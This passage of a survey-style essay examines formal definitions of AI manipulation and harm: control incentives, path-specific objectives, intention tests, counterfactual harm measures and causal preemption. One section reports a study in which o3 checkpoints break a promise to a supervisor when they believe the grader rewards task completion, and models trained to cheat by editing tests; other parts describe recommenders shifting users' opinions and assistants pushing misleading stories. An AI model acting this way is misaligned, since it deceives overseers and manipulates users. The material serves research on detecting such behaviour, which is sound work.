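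The incentive can also be tested for without numbers, using a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The incentive is possible if and only if some path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through X to its reward. An earlier definition counted anything the agent would like to control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

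In the example, the path runs from posts to opinion to clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest cutting it by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. If that model is trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, the reward again depends on the posts' influence on opinion.

The path test shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues add that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to act on it if it has too little data or training. A language model can pick up manipulative habits without such an incentive by imitating text from the internet.

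### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this analysis into a training method. It applies to what they call delicate state, a part of the world where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate action can easily do harm. Examples include political beliefs, which it may be unethical to rank at all, and market prices, which the law may forbid anyone to move on purpose.

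The designer first separates the delicate state Z from everything else, then chooses a default action ā and predicts how Z would develop after it. That prediction is the natural distribution. The agent scores each candidate action a by the reward

U_{π, Z_ā, a}

which is what it would earn by taking a and then following policy π if Z developed as it would have after ā. The action has its usual effect on everything except Z.

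In the clicks example, a default of apolitical posts fixes the user's opinion to the one in the first column, so the recommender compares 6 clicks with 5 and shows apolitical posts. With political posts as the default, it compares 4 with 8 in the second column and shows political posts. It can't gain by changing the user's opinion in either case, because the opinion is the same throughout each column. But with the second default it still shows political posts, and the real user's opinion shifts.

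A path-specific objective still needs a baseline, and a badly chosen one can bring back the conduct that the designer wanted to prevent. But the objective uses the baseline differently from a penalty on deviation, which can encourage interference and offsetting. With a path-specific objective, the agent neither gains nor loses by moving the user's opinion, so it has no reason to do either.

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate the natural distribution.

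| Method | What it assumes about the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | It develops as it would under a trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | It follows a simple rule of change | The designer knows how it usually develops |
| Fixed state | It stays as it is | The designer expects little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled method and the other two to be rules of thumb. Whichever method the designer uses, the prediction must not depend on the action the agent is choosing, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate state. Several of the tampering remedies described earlier, such as freezing the current reward function, are special cases of this approach in which the reward process is the delicate state.

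### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the agent earns only 1 point. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can clear the route by barging the person into the river, which earns no points in itself.

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, then takes the short way and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state method, so it evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, the short way earns nothing even after barging, so the agent goes the long way for 1 point. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the fixed state becomes "in the river" and the agent takes the short way.

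Farquhar and colleagues also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident and then used the open path. To judge the results, they added a version of the reward that subtracts 11 points for barging.

| Agent | Reward | Reward with the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | 1.43 | 0.9 |

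Here a designer could simply have written the penalty. The method is meant for cases in which nobody knows what the penalty should be.

This approach also doesn't discourage side effects. Suppose another route earns 10 points, and running along it knocks an angler into the water without changing the agent's speed. The reward doesn't depend on where the angler ends up, so the path-specific agent takes this route. A side-effects penalty like the one described earlier could prevent that.

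### When removing the incentive is not enough

Farquhar and colleagues then tried the method on a simulated recommender system that David Krueger and co-authors had built. Neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. By assumption, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as something the system was allowed to influence. They then changed the score that decided which networks survived.

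All three ways of estimating the natural distribution reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts over 100 runs, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed as much as before. But removing the incentive did not stop the drift. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random. Preferences also drifted faster when users saw the same topic often, which is what happens when a recommender is accurate.

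The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while being influenced from many directions. A single harmful example can show a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. They note that the earlier methods they generalize implicitly rely on the same assumption.

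Stability is most doubtful when actions that earn reward also tend to move the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues credit this problem to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), and give the example of users who find radicalizing content the most interesting. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for the clicks that the original user would have made. One feed earns 6 and moves the user's opinion by 1 point, while another earns 7 and moves it by 12. The recommender picks the second feed. It has no incentive to control the user's opinion, but the result is the same as if it did. The second feed would exceed a limit of 8 points from the no-assistant baseline.

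### What experiments cannot identify

Outside a simulation, a designer may be unable to calculate a path-specific objective. Suppose a feed makes a user read for longer, and reading time affects both their clicks and their opinion. The designer needs to know what the user would click if they read for the longer time but their opinion developed as if they had read for the shorter time. An experiment can give some users the feed and others the default, but it can't give one person both reading times at once. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem that rules out identifying such effects from experiments, except when the effects play out in a single time step.

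The designer can run both cases in a simulator and combine them, but without a simulator has to add assumptions, such as how outcomes in the two cases relate. A wrong estimate would still remove the incentive as long as the assumed course of the delicate state doesn't depend on the agent's action. It does the same harm as a wrong baseline, as with the political default above. The designer must also draw the arrows correctly, observe beliefs at least in part, and make the moral decision about which parts of a person are delicate.

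### Intention

An incentive belongs to a situation, whereas intention belongs to the agent's choice. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, hold that an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In simplified form, an agent following policy π intends the outcomes Y if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

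E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The ordinary agent in the ice cream example earns 10 by barging. If the person were going to end up in the river anyway, going straight down the short way would also earn 10, so the agent intended to put the person there.

By contrast, someone who burns down a garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process did not intend to destroy the car, because the fire would have been just as attractive if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must pass the same path test as an instrumental control incentive, so this definition also ignores side effects. It still needs a kind of baseline, because someone has to list the alternative policies the agent could have followed.

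The practical advantage of this test is that an observer doesn't need to know the system's goals. They can guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. When a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

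Another example shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. Telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed can also change other things that affect its response.

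### Varying the person

A different kind of test keeps the AI the same and varies the person. In the post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a butler AI serving breakfast to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to report an apparent missile attack. The butler knows that Petrov would decide differently after eggs than after porridge. It must either serve him something or let him go hungry, so it can't avoid influencing him. Armstrong concludes that an AI should know how it affects people's decisions but not take that influence into account when it acts.

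A commenter on the post suggested a way to recognise manipulation from outside. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would have ended up with blue ones whatever their preferences, the AI is probably manipulating them. A helpful AI would let the choice depend on what the person wants.

Another commenter replied that a shop might have only blue shoes in stock, and telling customers so would also lead them all to the same choice. To separate the two cases, one can measure how much the choice depends on preferences with and without the AI. Suppose that without the AI, 90% of people who prefer blue and 10% of those who prefer red would buy blue shoes in a fully stocked shop, a difference of 80 percentage points. If everyone buys blue after talking to the AI, the difference falls to zero. In the shop with only blue shoes, it is zero even without the AI. The test therefore still needs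 an inaction baseline for how much the choice depends on preferences, rather than for the choice itself.

The test also misses manipulation that follows the person's preferences. For example, an AI could talk every customer into the most expensive pair in their favourite colour. A third commenter objected that people have to imagine the alternatives to apply the test, and an AI could manipulate their ability to do so. The commenter who suggested the test replied that it was a way of thinking about manipulation and not a watertight definition.

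### Varying what the grader wants

Researchers can also vary the criteria of the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

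Stating the grader's wishes in a prompt could reveal the test, so the researchers change the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, memos and papers. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a coding feature f, while the company's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same tasks, and

grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second

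The documents describe only what each party rewards, so the model has no AI behaviour to imitate.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the documents need two opposed parties. In early trials with one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The model's behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the size of the shift couldn't be used to tell whom the model was trying to please.

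The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. For neutral choices of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader gap relative to users, company leadership and a fictional EU law rose during training. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described the company's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

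| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing each copy with the original model would have made it look as though learning that the grader rewards finishing the task makes a model more honest. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the original, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing the copies with each other removes any effect that the documents had on both. It also doesn't require either copy to represent what the model would naturally have believed.

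To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or leadership. The measure identified the right party in most comparisons, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this mainly to that version's weak training. They also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. The average grader gap for one coding feature was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

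The rise during training comes from a single run, and a small gap could mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs. Still, the method can detect a disposition before it does any damage. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a measure of outcomes in that setting would have found little wrong with it.

### Covertness and bypassed reasoning

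Some criteria for manipulation concern how a system influences people, so they depend less on knowing what a person would otherwise have thought. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. An assistant that openly argues for a policy isn't covert, whether it shifts the user's opinion by 1 point or 20. Covertness matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it.

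Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to agree that it did, and even designers often don't understand how their systems work. This lack of understanding also means that much of what recommenders already do may count as covert, so a criterion based on covertness alone would include a lot of harmless influence.

Some philosophers define manipulation as requiring an intent to exploit a person's weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues report that other definitions require only that the manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. This second kind of definition would be easier to apply to an AI that optimizes for clicks.

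A third criterion is whether the influence bypassed the person's reasoning. Making organ donation the default, for instance, raises registrations largely through inertia. This criterion can also count too much as manipulation, such as a story that plays on the emotions. Applying it may again require a counterfactual, though a small one: whether the influence would have worked if the person had stopped to think. That is easier to test than what they would have believed after a month without the AI. None of these criteria measures the size of an effect, so a definition that limits influence still needs a baseline.

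### Whether an explainer can be indifferent

Steven Byrnes, who criticized the inaction baseline, also objects to making an AI indifferent to what people end up wanting. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover unfamiliar truths and explain them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer way to make the point, which means optimizing for what the listener ends up believing. Because beliefs and desires are entangled, explaining well also means steering what the listener wants.

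The best reply is to permit only some of this steering. One commenter proposed that an AI should optimize for influence on people's beliefs only in certain permitted ways, often short-term ones. For example, an AI tutor would be allowed to try to get a student to understand today's lesson on taxation, but not to plan how the student will vote. With a path-specific objective, the designer would reward the AI for the student's understanding and treat the student's values and later decisions as "delicate", meaning that the AI should have no incentive to influence them. The lesson could still change the student's vote as a side effect, so this answer depends on how stable those values and decisions are under unintended influence.

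Another commenter pointed out that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory also wants the listener to understand. The shoe test can help here if the testers vary the evidence instead of the person. They could give the AI two versions of a data set that support opposite conclusions, and see whether its listeners' beliefs change with the data, as they would with a good explainer. A conspiracy theorist's listeners would reach the same conclusion both times. This works for questions of fact, but when a conversation changes what someone values, the testers have no evidence to swap.

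## Turning the comparison into a measure of harm

The size of a deviation from the baseline doesn't show whether the change was good or bad for anyone. A measure of harm also needs a scale of how well off people are. According to the counterfactual comparative account, the leading philosophical account of harm, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. The size of the harm or benefit is the difference in how well off they are with and without the event.

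This account appeals to people who write definitions because they can reuse the baseline they already have and don't need a list of bad outcomes. It also covers losses that involve no bad outcome. If someone stops a person from applying for a dream job they would have got, that person's life goes on as before, and the harm lies entirely in what they missed. In *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue for giving the account up, but they concede that no available rival explains why death harms the person who dies.

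### The expected shortfall against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a formula. They compare the action a that an agent took with a default action ā, such as giving a placebo. Leaving out background conditions, the harm of taking action a and getting outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

where U is the person's utility and Y_ā is the outcome that the default would have produced. For each outcome y* that the default might have produced, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would have been worse off. It then averages these shortfalls, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

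The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows what happens to 100 patients if the fatal reaction is equally common among those who would have survived untreated and those who would not.

| Drug | Survive | Survive, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
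|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Risky | 80 | 40 | 10 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the risky one. An agent that looks only at survival rates can't tell them apart, because benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

where b is the benefit. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

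### Penalizing harm

To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with

V = U − λh

This has the same form as a side-effects penalty, with the person's shortfall as the measure of deviation. The agent accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. With λ = 1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the risky drug 0.7.

Another of their examples shows how this differs from ordinary caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the clever trade, because that trade leaves the market's fluctuations in place and the penalty counts them as the assistant's doing. It either multiplies the investment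 or cancels it.

If the default is to leave the investment alone, the clever trade causes no harm, because Alice ends up $10 better off whatever the market does. But a harm-averse assistant makes this trade only if λ is above about 12. With a lower λ, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected gain of $1,900 outweighs λ times the expected harm of about $158. A designer who set λ to 10 would still get an assistant that could lose Alice thousands of dollars.

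#### Why outcomes are not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that training an agent on human feedback that marks down harmful results can't produce the same caution in every environment. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, there is some change in the environment after which the agent picks a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another would have caused less expected harm with at least as much expected utility. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and outcomes that matter enough that no action's worst result is as good as another's best.

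Suppose the risky drug still kills 20% of patients, but only those who would have died anyway. Its expected harm is then 0. If it kills only those who would have survived, its expected harm is 0.2. The survival rates are the same in both cases, so an objective based on outcomes gives the drug the same score. A designer could subtract a fixed amount from the score for each patient who dies after taking the risky drug, but no single amount is right for both cases.

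The harm-averse objective avoids this problem because it uses a causal model of how each patient would have responded. But the agent needs a source for that model, and it couldn't learn from retraining on outcomes which of the two cases it was in. The theorem is therefore better evidence that outcomes can't define harm than that a real agent could learn to avoid harm.

#### The drug-dose experiment

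Richens and colleagues also tested the objective on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model fitted to randomized trial data to predict how much each daily dose reduces symptoms, and they treated giving no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the dose that maximized the objective fell to 17.3 mg.

Near the most effective dose, giving up 0.2% of the effect halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% cuts it by 90%. But the expected harm was small to begin with, which is why λ had to be so large to change the dose. The model's parameters imply an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an expected improvement of about 10 points.

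### A default utility instead of a default action

Comparing an outcome with that of a default action can miss an obvious harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine for an illness, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, point out that the natural default is to prescribe the standard medicine, which is what the doctor did. Say the patient's utility is 0.2 after the reaction and would have been 0.7 without the medicine. The formula then compares 0.2 with 0.2 and gives a harm of zero. If the default were no treatment, the harm would be 0.5.

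Richens and colleagues allow a different default for each question about harm. Someone asking whether the medicine harmed the patient can compare it with no treatment, while someone asking whether the doctor was negligent can compare the doctor's choice with standard care. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the original question unanswered, because the definition doesn't determine which default to use.

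They propose a default utility d instead, which is a level of well-being and doesn't have to result from any particular action. Their definition also uses contrastive causation, in which one action rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. In the simplest cases, an action x that leads to outcome o harms a person if

u(o) < d, and u(o) < u(o′) for some alternative action x′

where o′ is the outcome that x′ would have produced. The full definition allows the analyst to hold other facts fixed when replacing x with x′, which matters when a backup cause is waiting. It also reserves the term "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would not really have turned out worse.

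If the default utility is 0.7, the allergic patient's utility of 0.2 is below it. Prescribing the medicine rather than withholding it also caused the patient's utility to be 0.2 rather than 0.7, so the doctor harmed the patient.

The default utility also separates harming someone from failing to help them. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if Batman had given them to him, which the comparative account counts as harm. If the default is the utility of having no clubs, Batman hasn't harmed Robin. The default can vary with custom, so withholding a tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips.

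The comparison with an alternative is also necessary. Suppose the default is full health, but the best surgery can do for a disease is give temporary relief. A successful operation leaves the patient below the default, but it did no harm because nothing else would have been better.

#### What the default utility costs

Since x′ can be any available action, the result depends on which actions the analyst lists. The table applies both definitions to the mild and risky drugs and shows the share of patients whom each option harms, assuming that reactions to the two drugs are independent of each other and of whether the patient would survive untreated.

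| Option | Default action: no treatment | Default utility: survival, with all three options available |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Mild drug | 0% | 16% |
| Risky drug | 10% | 16% |

The mild drug now harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after taking it and four-fifths of those would have lived on the risky drug. The distinction between the drugs disappears unless the analyst compares each one only with no treatment.

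The two groups also disagree about omissions. Suppose Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, and a thief then robs Robin, but would have been deterred if Robin had been holding a club. If the default is Robin's utility with no clubs and no robbery, Batman harmed Robin. Richens and colleagues think Batman merely failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin because they treat harm as morally neutral. On their account, Batman can have harmed Robin without being to blame, so a definition of misconduct built on it would need a separate test for blame.

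Beckers and colleagues' definition only determines whether harm occurred, and they measure its amount in separate work. The definition is hard to compute in large models, because the analyst has to search through alternatives and facts to hold fixed. But Beckers and colleagues expect policymakers to need only a few variables to describe most of the cases they care about. Richens and colleagues note that the definition can't handle their drug-dose model, in which the dose can take any value.

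### Comparisons that run in a circle

Another problem appears when there are three or more options and the measure is the probability of harm. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a hypothetical choice between three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. They rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) and use the rank as the utility.

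| Option | Possible outcomes, with rank | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 death (1), 5/6 latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 cure with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 cure without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

A switch harms a patient if their outcome is worse, by any amount, than it would have been without the switch. Trials don't show how the same patient would have done on two options, so each probability is given as a range. The last column gives the probability if a patient's outcomes under different options are independent.

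| Switch | Probability of harm | Probability of benefit | Harm if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 5/12 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 5/12 |
| No treatment to weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 | 25/36 |

Suppose a clinic switches treatments whenever the switch is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them. It moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics are more likely to harm a patient than help them compared with no treatment, so under its rule the clinic switches back to no treatment.

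The circle arises because the rule ignores the size of each harm. Moving from no treatment to weak antibiotics makes most patients worse off by one rank, while the few who would have died gain at least two. Sawant and Stensrud also consider giving harm more weight than benefit. If harm counts more than twice as much, the clinic never makes either of the first two switches, no matter how the patients' outcomes are related.

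Richens and colleagues' measure includes the size of the harm, so it doesn't produce this circle. A harm-averse agent switches only if expected utility rises by more than the penalty, and a series of such switches can't lead back to the start. But all three options here have the same expected utility, so expected harm equals expected benefit for every switch. The agent therefore stays with the default option, which means that whoever sets the default determines the treatment.

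#### The interventionist alternative

Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call an interventionist definition. A new treatment a₂ is harmful relative to the existing treatment a₁ if

E[μ(Y^a₂)] − E[μ(Y^a₁)] < 0

where μ is the utility function and Y^a is the outcome under treatment a. This compares two averages, both of which a randomized trial can estimate. It can't run in a circle, because each treatment has a single score.

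This definition loses the distinction that motivated the counterfactual definition. By this definition, the mild and risky drugs are equally harmful because they have the same average outcome, even though the risky drug kills people who would have lived. It also requires someone to decide how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas counting harms requires only a ranking of outcomes.

The choice of utility scale can reverse the result. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics score 6, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment scores about 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong ones 5. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order. The formula of Richens and colleagues also requires a utility scale, so this problem is not a reason to prefer it.

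### What trials and behaviour can show

A trial gives the share of patients who survive with a treatment and the share who survive without it, but not how many belong to both groups. If these shares are p₁ and p₀, the probability that the treatment kills someone who would otherwise have lived is between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

For the mild drug, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.8, so the range is 0 to 0.2. The risky drug has the same range. Even a perfect trial of each drug couldn't show which was safer by this measure, so a doctor would need to know how the drugs work.

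Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that patients who do well on one treatment also tend to do well on another. Sawant and Stensrud object that no experiment can test this assumption, because it concerns two outcomes that never both occur in the same patient. When the outcome is simply life or death, data on patients' characteristics can also narrow the range, but usually not to a single value.

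#### Learning a policy that avoids harm

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to avoid harm in spite of this problem. At each step, they subtract β times the harm rate from the outcome, where the harm rate is the probability that the chosen action a does worse than a reference action a′. They then apply a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted outcomes. In the version they work out in detail, the harm rate is

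HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

Here r and r′ are the average outcomes of the two actions for patients in the same condition, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ measures how closely a patient's outcome under one action tracks their outcome under the other. No one can estimate ρ from data, so the researchers have to assume a value, and they recommend trying several.

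The assumption can greatly change the harm rate. Suppose a drug raises the average outcome by 1 point and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5 and about 1% if ρ is 0.9, although the trial data would look the same in each case.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, using one of four drug combinations as the reference. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated harm rate of 26.8% and an average outcome of 6.06. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 6.5% and 13.0%, depending on β and ρ, and the outcome fell to between 4.90 and 5.70. The historical treatments did worse on both measures, with a harm rate of 38.3% and an outcome of 3.35. The penalized policy's outcomes are 6% to 19% lower than those without the penalty, though Li and colleagues call them comparable. The harm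 rates of the unpenalized and historical policies don't change with ρ, which suggests that they used a single correlation throughout the evaluation.

Like a stepwise inaction baseline, the method starts each comparison from the patient's current condition, so it can miss harm that an early choice of drug causes a year later.

#### What an AI system believes about harm

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer who sees only an AI system's decisions and their results can work out no more than a range for how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause. This is true even if we assume that the system acts as if it has a causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision.

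Suppose a medical AI gives a patient group a risky drug and correctly expects 80% to survive with it and 50% without it. The AI might believe that the drug kills only people who would have died anyway, or that everyone the drug kills would have lived without it. Its decisions and their results could be the same either way. Applying a rule against knowingly causing harm would therefore require evidence from inside the system or further assumptions about its model.

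### When chance decides the counterfactual

In some cases there may be no fact about what would have happened. Pitcovski and Peet raise this problem for a world in which physical processes involve real chance. Suppose someone dies at 20, and their life could have continued in four equally close ways, worth 2, 4, 6 and −10. In the last, a freak quantum event damages their brain and leaves them in constant pain. Death was up to 6 worse for them than the good continuations but 10 better than the bad one. The laws of physics allow freak events after almost anything, so the value of nearly every event would be indeterminate between a great harm and a great benefit.

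One response is to insist that a single continuation is closest as a brute fact, but then nobody could know whether a given event was harmful. Others are to judge by what happens in most continuations, or to ignore the atypical ones. Pitcovski and Peet argue that all of these responses give strange results when a freak event actually happens.

In their example, a person's life is on course to be worth −100. A process begins that would raise it to 150, but an event stops the process. A freak occurrence, possible only because of that event, then raises the life's value to 200. The event benefited the person by 50, since their life would otherwise have been worth 150. But if the event had not happened, the natural comparison would have been with a world where it happened without the freak occurrence, leaving the life worth −100. The event's absence would therefore have counted as a benefit of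 250, more than the event itself, even though it would have left the person worse off.

A formula that weights outcomes by probability handles freak events well when used to judge an action in advance. If the painful life has a one-in-a-million chance and the other three continuations are equally likely, the painful life barely affects the expected harm of the death, which is about 4. Judging an action by its actual outcome is less reliable. An AI system that stopped the process in the example would seem to have helped the person by 50, although anyone assessing the decision beforehand would have expected it to harm them by about 250.

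## Checking the definition against preemption and overdetermination

The comparisons so far are based on the assumption that the effect would not have happened without the conduct. This assumption fails in preemption, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise, and in overdetermination, where two causes act together and each alone would have been enough.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, gives a standard example of preemption. An assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and dies. If the assassin had not poisoned it, a backup would have. Let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if the backup does, and D be 1 if the victim dies. Then

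A = 1

B = 1 − A

D = max(A, B)

Replacing the first equation with A = 0 removes the assassin's act. B then becomes 1, so D is still 1. What Hitchcock calls the simple theory of causation holds that one event causes another if and only if the second counterfactually depends on the first. By that test, the assassin did not cause the death. The backup did nothing, so it seems that nobody caused it.

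*Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) illustrates overdetermination with a case in which two people independently shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. If one of them had not fired, the other's shot would still have killed the victim, so on the comparative account neither shooter did any harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when a nearby rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. On the comparative account, the drone did the refugees no harm, because the rebels would have killed them anyway.

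### Two assistants and ten copies

In the opening example, a user's support for a policy would be 48 without a news assistant and is 55 with one. Suppose the assistant raises support with misleading stories, the user is worse off as a result, and the limit on influence is 6 points. An assistant acting alone exceeds this limit because it raises support by 7 points.

Two versions of this case add a second assistant, from another company. In the preemption version, the second assistant stays silent, but it would have moved the user to 55 with the same stories if the first had not spoken. In the overdetermination version, both assistants push the stories, and either alone would have been enough. In a third version, one company runs ten copies of a model on ten sites that the user visits, and all ten push the stories. The user moves to 55 if at least six copies push them, and otherwise stays at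 48.

| Case | Actual support | Support without one speaker | Support if nobody speaks | Influence of one | Influence of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 55 | 48 | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| Second assistant in reserve | 55 | 55 | 48 | 0 | 7 |
| Both assistants speak | 55 | 55 | 48 | 0 | 7 |
| Ten copies speak | 55 | 55 | 48 | 0 | 7 |

An auditor who switched off the copies one at a time would see a drop of 7 points after the fifth and no change after any other. No single copy is necessary or sufficient for the shift. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, calls the status of such factors a key challenge in explaining complex events.

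Even an uncertain backup lowers the first assistant's expected influence. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so suppose the second assistant would have pushed the stories with probability p. The first assistant's expected influence is then 7(1 − p), which is 3.5 points if p is 0.5 and 0.7 if p is 0.9. It therefore counts as less manipulative when its rivals are more likely to manipulate people.

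The zeros also affect training. Suppose each assistant earns 5 points for pushing the stories and loses 1 point for each point of influence, measured against its own silence. If the other assistant is silent, pushing the stories scores 5 − 7 = −2, which is worse than the 0 for staying silent. If the other is already pushing them, joining in scores 5 − 0 = 5. So if both assistants start out manipulating the user, each would score lower by stopping, even though the penalty would deter either one alone.

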